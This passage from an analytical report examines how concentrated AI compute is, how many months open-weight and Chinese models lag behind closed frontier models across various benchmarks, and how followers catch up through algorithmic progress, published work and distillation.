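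China's own chips are a partial substitute. Huawei's Ascend 910C has roughly 80% of the H100's speed on paper, so the same run would need about 46,000 of them. But SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, has no EUV machines, and US rules have restricted China's access to HBM since December 2024. Software is another difficulty. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, could not complete a successful run and went back to Nvidia for training. In January 2026 Z.ai released an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware, so training on Chinese chips is possible, at least for some models.

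Most leading Chinese language models whose training hardware is known were trained on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on H800s. Other developers rent chips abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers. Smugglers have also supplied some chips. Renting both weakens export controls and helps newcomers, because a developer can train a model without owning a cluster.

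Export controls have probably made Chinese models more expensive and delayed some of them. The controls show how a country can use the concentration of chipmaking to restrict AI, which would be much harder if dozens of countries had leading-edge fabs. But they are poor evidence that AI naturally concentrates, because a government imposed them.

### Who owns and who uses the world's AI compute

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Many were still in transit or awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total in operation.

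Google owned about a quarter of all the AI compute sold and Meta roughly a tenth, but both need much of it for advertising and recommendations, and Google also rents out a large part. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimated how much compute five developers actually used. The last column divides its central estimates by 16 million.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Share of world compute in operation |
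|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together, the five developers used about 38% of the world's operating AI compute, or 51% if only 12 million H100-equivalents were running. These figures cover research, training and serving customers, so they don't show how much compute each developer had for making new models. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025.

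The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed its electrical capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales of each model. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave nearly the same result, 1.64 million. The main source for Anthropic was a memo to investors from OpenAI, which has reasons to misstate a rival's number. DeepMind's figure depends on a guess that it used slightly less than half of Google's operating chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far, so it does not show where the leading Chinese companies would rank.

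### Whether this counts as concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among five firms scores 2,000. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The score for AI compute depends on which market one measures.

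| Market | Approximate HHI | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| All AI compute in use, end of 2025 | 325 to 560 | No other user was larger than SpaceXAI |
| Compute of the five developers alone | 2,200 | Nobody else belongs in the market |
| Signed computing contracts, November 2026 | 4,000 | AIStockWire's list is complete |
| Leading-edge chip manufacturing | At least 8,100 | TSMC has the 90% share that analysts often give it |

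AI compute is not concentrated by the broadest measure. Most of it belonged to neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use only about 0.2% of it for three months. If only the five developers are counted, compute is highly concentrated, but their shares are fairly even, whereas TSMC is far ahead of every other leading-edge manufacturer. The contract figures suggest that compute could become more concentrated, though they would look less extreme if they included what Google and Meta build for themselves.

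Epoch AI illustrates how quickly use could become concentrated. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. After *t* years their share is

$$0.20 \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

which is about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Everyone else would be left with 16%, but of a total 243 times as large. Other developers and users would still have almost 50 times as much compute as they started with, enough to train models far beyond today's, while the two leaders would have 1,024 times as much.

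Growth at that rate probably can't last. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leaders used most of the world's compute, they could quadruple their own again only if chipmakers and data center builders expanded much faster. Epoch AI expects the leaders' growth to slow within a few years unless AI greatly accelerates the whole economy. Until then, the leaders can keep expanding partly by outbidding smaller users for chips, and a shortage would harm newcomers most during that period.

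## How many months later developers are behind

Measured lags in AI are much shorter than those in chipmaking. SMIC reached 7nm four to five years after TSMC, whereas the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are roughly two to ten months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide partly because followers do better at some tasks than others, and partly because researchers define the start and end of the lag differently.

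### Looking back and looking forward

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on January 20, 2025, and R1 passed several score levels that o1-preview had been first to reach. The lag is the 130 days between the two releases, or 4.3 months.

This lag is backward-looking. In January 2025, DeepSeek was where the frontier had been 4.3 months earlier. But OpenAI had released the full version of o1 in December, and nobody could yet know how long an open-weight model would take to match it. A backward-looking figure doesn't show whether the leader has just made a large jump.

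In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. But from the trend in Chinese models' scores, it projected that Chinese developers would take 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected organizations in April.

### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, can compare models that have taken different tests. As scaling01 explains, it estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark, so that the following formula fits all the known scores as well as possible:

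$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Using this index, Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023, with a score gap of about seven points. For January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of eight points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

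Both the index scores and the lags are uncertain. Epoch AI randomly resamples its benchmark results, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates every model's score. It repeats this many times and counts how often the open-weight model beats each closed model that once led. If the open-weight model wins in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up. For each day in the period, it then finds the last date when the best closed model was one the open-weight model had caught up with, and counts the days since.

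Suppose closed models A, B and C led in turn, with B replacing A six months ago and C replacing B three months ago. An open-weight model beats A in 60% of the samples, B in 10% and C in 2%. Under the 5% rule, it has caught up with B, so its lag is three months. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, it has caught up only with A, so its lag is six months. When Epoch AI applied the stricter rule to its 2026 data, the average lag rose from four months to six.

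The score gap supports the longer figure. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024, so eight points correspond to

$$\frac{8}{14} \times 12 \approx 7 \text{ months}$$

Six or seven months is therefore probably a better estimate for early 2026 than four, which depends on a generous definition of catching up. The lag in months can also shrink or grow while the score gap stays the same, because it depends on how fast scores rise. If the frontier rose by only six points a year, a follower eight points behind would need 16 months to reach today's level.

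Scores also rise in steps as new models come out, which makes any single lag imprecise. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. It came out 8.4 months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag is somewhere between those two figures.

### Gaps in percent

News reports often give the gap as a percentage of performance. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models' shortfall fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the gap was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

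These percentages do not measure time and, like any measure with an upper limit, they can fall simply because the tests have become too easy. For example, models with ECI scores of 150 and 158 would score 50% and 69% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 130, they would score 88% and 94%. The same eight-point difference in capability produces a gap of 19 percentage points on the harder test and six on the easier one.

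### Public and private tests

An independent study of 17 benchmarks, done before Kimi K3 came out, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with secret questions. The researchers set score levels on each benchmark, at every five percentage points for most, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each level. This gave about 110 lags, each dated by the open-weight model's release.

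The likely reason is that a public test's questions can end up in training data by accident, or developers can train on similar problems until the score rises. The model then does better on the test than on other work of the same kind. Closed developers can do this too, but the results suggest that open-weight developers do it more. The researchers suspected that the lag on ordinary work was longer still, because developers also train models on the kinds of task found in private tests, and the big closed developers learn more from business customers.

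Under other explanations, the private figure is too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through an outside hosting company, and a small fault in the host's software can lower their scores without anyone noticing. Some private tests aren't fully private, and OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to reach a level early through luck.

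CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, avoided the hosting problem by running its own copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the setup, and still found a lag of about eight months. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
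|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly secret | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | Secret | 44% | 60% | 78% |

CAISI combined nine tests using a method similar to Epoch AI's. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

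CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it can't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But secrecy alone doesn't explain why some gaps in the table are large and others small. DeepSeek's model was also far behind on the hacking puzzles, which are public. GPQA-Diamond could hardly show a large gap, because all three models scored close to the maximum.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind. CAISI judged its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On PortBench it scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. CAISI also noted that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended, so a tester who left it out could overstate the lag.

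### Six answers for one model

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 shows how much the choice of test matters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, which means building the web pages that users see. A week later, American and British government testers found it far behind the best US models at hacking.

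| Measure | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Arena's front-end coding test | None |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 months |
| ECI (preliminary score) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 months |
| Attack on a simulated company network | No lag in months: 17 of 32 steps completed, compared with 28.5 for the best US models |

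scaling01 calculated the figures for the Intelligence Index and the ECI. The index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, which Moonshot had also emphasized in its own published results. scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a better measure of general capability. A company choosing a model to build websites might reasonably prefer the first. Someone who wants to know whether Moonshot could soon build a model that does original mathematics should prefer the second.

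### The latest readings

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index, which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

| Model | Weights published | Lag on that day | Lag on December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
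| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323. American open-weight developers were about three months behind Chinese ones, even though US export controls don't restrict the chips American developers can buy.

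The last two columns differ because a follower's lag grows by a day each day until it releases a better model. If a developer publishes a model every 90 days and each is 60 days behind at release, the developer's lag grows from 60 days to 150 before the next release and averages 105. The release-day lags that developers like to quote are therefore shorter than the average lag that users of open-weight models experience.

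### Hacking and other particular skills

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In the second kind, a model had to carry out a long attack by itself on a simulated network of around 20 computers. On one of these attacks, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

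Open-weight models may thus be further behind on long tasks than on short ones, though AISI considers the evidence from the networks weaker because it had only a few networks. A model can also stop halfway through an attack either because it can't exploit the next flaw or because it loses track of its plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so they may have been slightly closer than its results suggest.

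Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and put open models 5.7 months behind. Lyptus also found that the length of the tasks models could complete, measured in human working time, had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a model with that lag can complete tasks about half as long as the leader can. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out the next month. The UK institute found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three simulated networks, implying a lag of about five months.

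Open-weight models were also about seven months behind in Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. When a skill improves that quickly, a model seven months behind can fail most of the time at a task the best model usually gets right.

### Lags between the leading companies

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones doesn't show how closely the closed developers follow each other. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's published scores and release dates, shows how many months after the first company each of the others reached roughly the same ECI level. The last Moonshot figures use scaling01's preliminary score for Kimi K3.

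| ECI level | First to reach it | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 | OpenAI, August 2025 | – | 3.4 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| About 153.5 | Google, November 2025 | 0.8 | – | 2.6 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| About 155 | OpenAI and Anthropic, February 2026 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within four months of each other at every level, and the same company did not always lead. None of them had an advantage like TSMC's. Moonshot was a few months further behind, but its lag behind the first company was not hugely longer than those among the top three.

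All of Meta's figures come from one model, Muse Spark, released in April 2026. It reached GPT-5's level eight months late but Opus 4.6's level only two months late. A developer that rarely releases models can therefore look far behind or nearly level, depending on which model it is compared with. The scores are uncertain by several points, so lags of a few weeks aren't reliable.

### When a capability reaches a home computer

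Kimi K3 needs a server that costs far more than most people can afford. A capability becomes much harder to control once it runs on hardware sold in shops. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier.

For example, a small Qwen model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, slightly above the 52 of OpenAI's o1, which was then 7.8 months old. But users who voted on answers in a public ranking still preferred o1. On that measure, the Qwen model had passed only a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released more than nine months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers are especially likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

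These figures are more than a year old, and the largest models have grown since. If they still hold, a capability reaches organizations that can afford a server after roughly half a year and owners of a good gaming computer after about a year. A gaming computer runs such a model slowly and only one or two copies at a time, so its owner could not use it on the scale that a large company can.

### Models that nobody outside has used

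These lags start when the leader releases a model, but the leader's staff may have been using it for months by then. scaling01 notes that Mythos Preview was available to Anthropic's employees from February 24, 2026, though it may have changed before its announcement on April 7. The public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 came out on June 9.

Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's level on the Progress Index, and Fable 5 and Mythos Preview have similar estimated scores on the ECI. If the two are treated as equal, the lag before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on November 4 depends on the starting date:

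| Clock starts when | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public | June 9 | 4.9 months |
| Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations | April 7 | 6.9 months |
| Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview | February 24 | 8.3 months |

Followers also hold models back for a while, which works in the other direction. The lag in developing a capability is

$$\text{lag between releases} + \text{leader's delay} - \text{follower's delay}$$

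If a follower releases its model three months after the leader, but the leader tested its model for four months before release and the follower for one, the follower is six months behind in development. scaling01 thinks American developers' more thorough safety testing might make the true gap about a month longer than the gap between releases. The difference could be larger now that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. In November, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored well above Fable 5.2 on the company's own index.

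The lag counted from public release matters for prices, since customers can't buy a model that only the developer's staff can use. The lag counted from the earliest date matters for whether a leader can use its models to speed up its own research and extend its lead, as Korinek and Vipra feared. Outsiders can measure the first lag fairly well but can only guess at the second.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

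The evidence conflicts on whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, but the first figure covers almost three years and the second only five months, so the increase may mean little. The study of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. This result is more convincing because it appeared in both the public and the private tests, which had no benchmarks in common. But AISI found that the lag in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026.

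SemiAnalysis argues against describing the lag with a single trend line. It divides the history of language models into three eras, of early scaling, reasoning and agents, each of which began when a closed developer jumped ahead. It found that open-weight models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time they had needed in the previous era. If that continued, leads would soon last only weeks. But three eras allow only two comparisons, and the result depends on which models and tests represent each era. The pattern of jumps is more plausible than the halving, and it would explain why the lag looked short in January 2025 and longer a year later.

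Trend lines can also give opposite forecasts for the same developers. When scaling01 extended them in July 2026, they showed that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but never on the ECI. The ECI forecast had Moonshot matching Mythos Preview in late December 2026. If K3.1 Pro's score on the Progress Index is a good guide, Moonshot did so about seven weeks early. That is some evidence of faster catch-up since the summer, but it comes from one company and two releases.

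The lags are also shorter than the difference in spending would suggest. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 11 times as much per month on R&D compute as Z.ai. If effective compute rises 14.4-fold a year, as the growth rates used earlier imply, a company with an eleventh of the leader's budget should be almost 11 months behind. CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 six months behind, the lag expected of a company with a quarter of the budget. Models that the leaders had not yet released could account for some of the difference. The rest would mean that Z.ai got more from each dollar than the leaders did.

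## How later developers catch up

A company with a small fraction of the leaders' budget can stay within months of them only if it needs much less compute to reach the same capability. Better algorithms reduce that compute for everyone. Followers can also read papers, build on published weights, train on the outputs of the leaders' models, or learn that an approach works. Together these can explain most of the measured lag, but one training run often uses several of them, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

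### How fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold fall each year. They used 231 models and measured each one's loss in predicting text, *L*. They assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data:

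$$L = \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

*N*eff is the number of parameters and *D*eff the amount of training data, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially over time. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes gains from reinforcement learning.

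Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind Epoch AI's index to measure general capability, *C*, instead of loss. They related it to training compute, *F*:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). With the average values of Δ*b* and *k*, that is exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. The estimate of *k* comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Two families gave yearly falls of fourfold and fivefold, but Llama 3.1 gave 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is from no improvement to 50-fold.

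The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper examined models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it identified the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The median line showed the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. A weighted average gave 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title.

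Over two years, the differences between these estimates become very large. The last column shows how the cost of a $160 million training run would change under each estimate if chip prices stayed the same.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | What it covers | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | $18 million |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | About 6-fold | General capability of the best models | $4.4 million |
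| MIRI, median | 16-fold | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | $625,000 |
| MIRI, weighted average | About 60-fold | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | $44,000 |

### Why the estimates differ

The two lower figures measure how much the best models have gained from better algorithms. MIRI's figures measure catch-up, or how quickly other developers reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Catch-up should be faster, because followers know what the leader achieved and can train on its model's outputs. The period covered also matters, because the older study ends before reasoning models appeared.

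The data of Mertens and colleagues yield nearly the whole range of estimates, depending on which models and gains are counted. The smallest amount of compute that achieved a modest score on a broad knowledge test fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. If these falls took the whole period from January 2023 to March 2025, they averaged about sixfold and 60-fold a year. But Mertens and colleagues credited methods that all developers shared with only a 7.5-fold gain between their first and last groups of models, or a little over threefold a year.

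Inefficient models can also exaggerate catch-up. In MIRI's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to score 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with perhaps a tenth of the compute, a difference that reflects Grok 3's inefficiency more than a week of algorithmic progress. A critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which both used a lot of compute for their capability, accounted for the result. When the analyst removed both, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models did not account for the result but still thought the method unreliable, because the estimates for individual scores ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold.

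The 16-fold figure is therefore more trustworthy than the 60-fold one, though it may still be too high. Developers are more likely to have trained newer models for the benchmarks in the index. Many newer models are also reasoning models, which need less training compute for a given score partly because they use more compute for each answer. The analyst forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall 20-fold over the following year, and even the critic expected it to fall about 13-fold.

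Two Alibaba models show how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance can fall. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold fall in a year. But Alibaba trained the newer model partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, whose compute isn't included in the comparison. An outside developer without access to such models would have needed more compute.

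Falling prices for using models are an even poorer guide to training costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites prices for a fixed capability falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Developers achieve part of this reduction by spending more on training, because using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can make a model about ten times cheaper to run.

Double counting can also inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how such a figure might be too high. Suppose a company buys more chips, chip utilization falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers get it back to 60%. If the company counts their work as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same improvement twice.

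### Gains that appear only at large scale

The compute a developer uses also affects how much it gains from an algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the changes they tested, such as better optimizers, each gave less than a twofold gain, and that combining them gave less than the product of their separate gains. At the scale of notable models in 2023, they attributed 88% of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to two advances: the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM, and Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data.

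Because these two advances become more valuable as training runs grow, algorithms can appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. If a developer adopted a modern transformer and then only bought more compute, its algorithms would seem to improve about 63% a year relative to the LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Anson Ho, the lead author of both lower estimates, has largely accepted the criticism.

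Followers can't rely on algorithms alone. If a follower's compute stops growing, it stops receiving the algorithmic gains that depend on scale, even if it knows everything the leaders know. Scale also affects who makes discoveries. A method that works only at large scale may look useless in a small experiment, so a company that can't afford a larger one might discard it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The leaders are therefore more likely to find the next one, but a follower that hears about it can skip the failed attempts.

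### Papers, data and weights

Published knowledge can make an old capability very cheap to reproduce. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026 the programmer Andrej Karpathy's public project nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. By a rough breakdown, cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, software that uses the chips more efficiently by 2.5, and better data by 8.

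Data may matter even more than that. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared two ways of improving on GPT-2. One replaced its design with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, and the other replaced its type of training text with a modern, much better filtered collection. Data accounted for most of the gain, though they warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* supports their result, since it found an improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stayed the same. A follower can download filtered web text for free, but not the expert-written material that leading developers buy.

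Published weights save a follower the most work because they provide a finished model to start from, though that model is usually months behind the best closed one. Publication also helps leaders such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can adopt methods from DeepSeek's papers without publishing their own.

### Knowing that something works

A follower can save money even if the leader reveals almost nothing. Suppose that ten approaches look equally promising, each costs $100 million to test, and only one works. A company that has to test all ten to be sure of its choice spends $1 billion. A follower that knows which one worked spends $100 million. If it knows only that one of the ten worked, it needs 5.5 attempts on average, at a total cost of $550 million, and can be confident of finding the one that works.

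Rivals gained this kind of knowledge from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length, and that the model's results improved with more training and more time to think. OpenAI didn't publish the method, but rivals knew which approach to try, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Denain and Wu also mention that followers can learn what the leaders did from rumors and by analyzing a model's behavior, neither of which requires a leak of code or weights.

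### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If a developer has the teacher's weights, it can train the student to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they send the teacher many questions, discard the bad answers and train the student to predict the good ones. This is useful for teaching a model to write programs, use tools or solve problems step by step.

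In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It put the total at more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. MiniMax collected the most, with more than 13 million exchanges, Denain and Wu report. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and outsiders can't inspect its records.

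Thirteen million exchanges is a small amount of data for a training run, though a large amount for one customer to collect. If each contained 2,000 tokens, MiniMax would have gathered 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. At $15 per million tokens, they would have cost about $390,000, or 0.3% of MiniMax's yearly spending on R&D compute. Distillation on this scale is a cheap source of examples for the later stages of training, where a small amount of good material can make a large difference, but it can't replace pretraining.

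Companies have tried to prevent distillation. Their terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, and OpenAI has hidden o1's full reasoning from the start, partly for competitive reasons. Anthropic said it was building systems to detect suspicious patterns of use and sharing information with other developers. But 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. A developer that sells answers to the public can make distillation slower and more expensive, but it probably can't stop it.

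In April 2025 a US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used distillation to copy American models. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though its web data contained some. A year after the committee's report, the White House's science office accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation and said it would share information about it with American developers.

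Distillation is difficult to prove from a model's behavior. Z.ai's GLM-5, for example, often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence, because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

### How much capability distillation transfers

Early attempts transferred style better than ability. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers nearly as much as ChatGPT's, but the models hardly improved on tests of knowledge and reasoning unless the training answers covered similar tasks. This casts doubt on the user comparison that impressed Google's Luke Sernau, in which a $100 chat model did well against ChatGPT.

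In 2025, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's full reasoning. The model did much better than one of the same size that had learned through its own reinforcement learning.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 80% | 72% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's outputs | 73% | 62% |
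| Qwen 32B, own reinforcement learning | 47% | 55% |

Distillation closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between the self-taught model and R1 in mathematics, but only about two-fifths in science, which depends more on stored knowledge. DeepSeek also had ideal conditions, because it owned the teacher model and could see all its reasoning. A company that copies Claude or GPT through an API has less access to the model it is copying.

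Distillation can bring a developer close to the best model it can query, but a model trained only to imitate another is unlikely to surpass it by much. To go further, the developer needs its own reinforcement learning and a strong base model, both of which take compute. Lambert may be right that distillation contributed little to Moonshot's Kimi K3, even if it helped weaker developers a good deal.

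### Testing the lag formula

The lag formula predicts that a follower will be over 14 months behind if the leader's budget is 25 times the follower's, budgets grow 2.4-fold a year and efficiency improves sixfold a year. Most measured lags are shorter, between three and ten months. The table shows the predicted lag in months under other assumptions, including the higher catch-up rates.

| Yearly fall in compute | Leader spends 25 times as much | 15 times as much | 5 times as much |
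|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 19.6 | 16.5 | 9.8 |
| 6-fold | 14.5 | 12.2 | 7.2 |
| 16-fold | 10.6 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| 60-fold | 7.8 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

MIRI's median estimate alone lowers the prediction for a 25-fold ratio to less than 11 months. The estimate includes models that learned from other models, so part of the improvement may come from distillation. But Ho, Denain and colleagues got similar results with and without distilled models, so distillation probably isn't the main reason the estimates differ.

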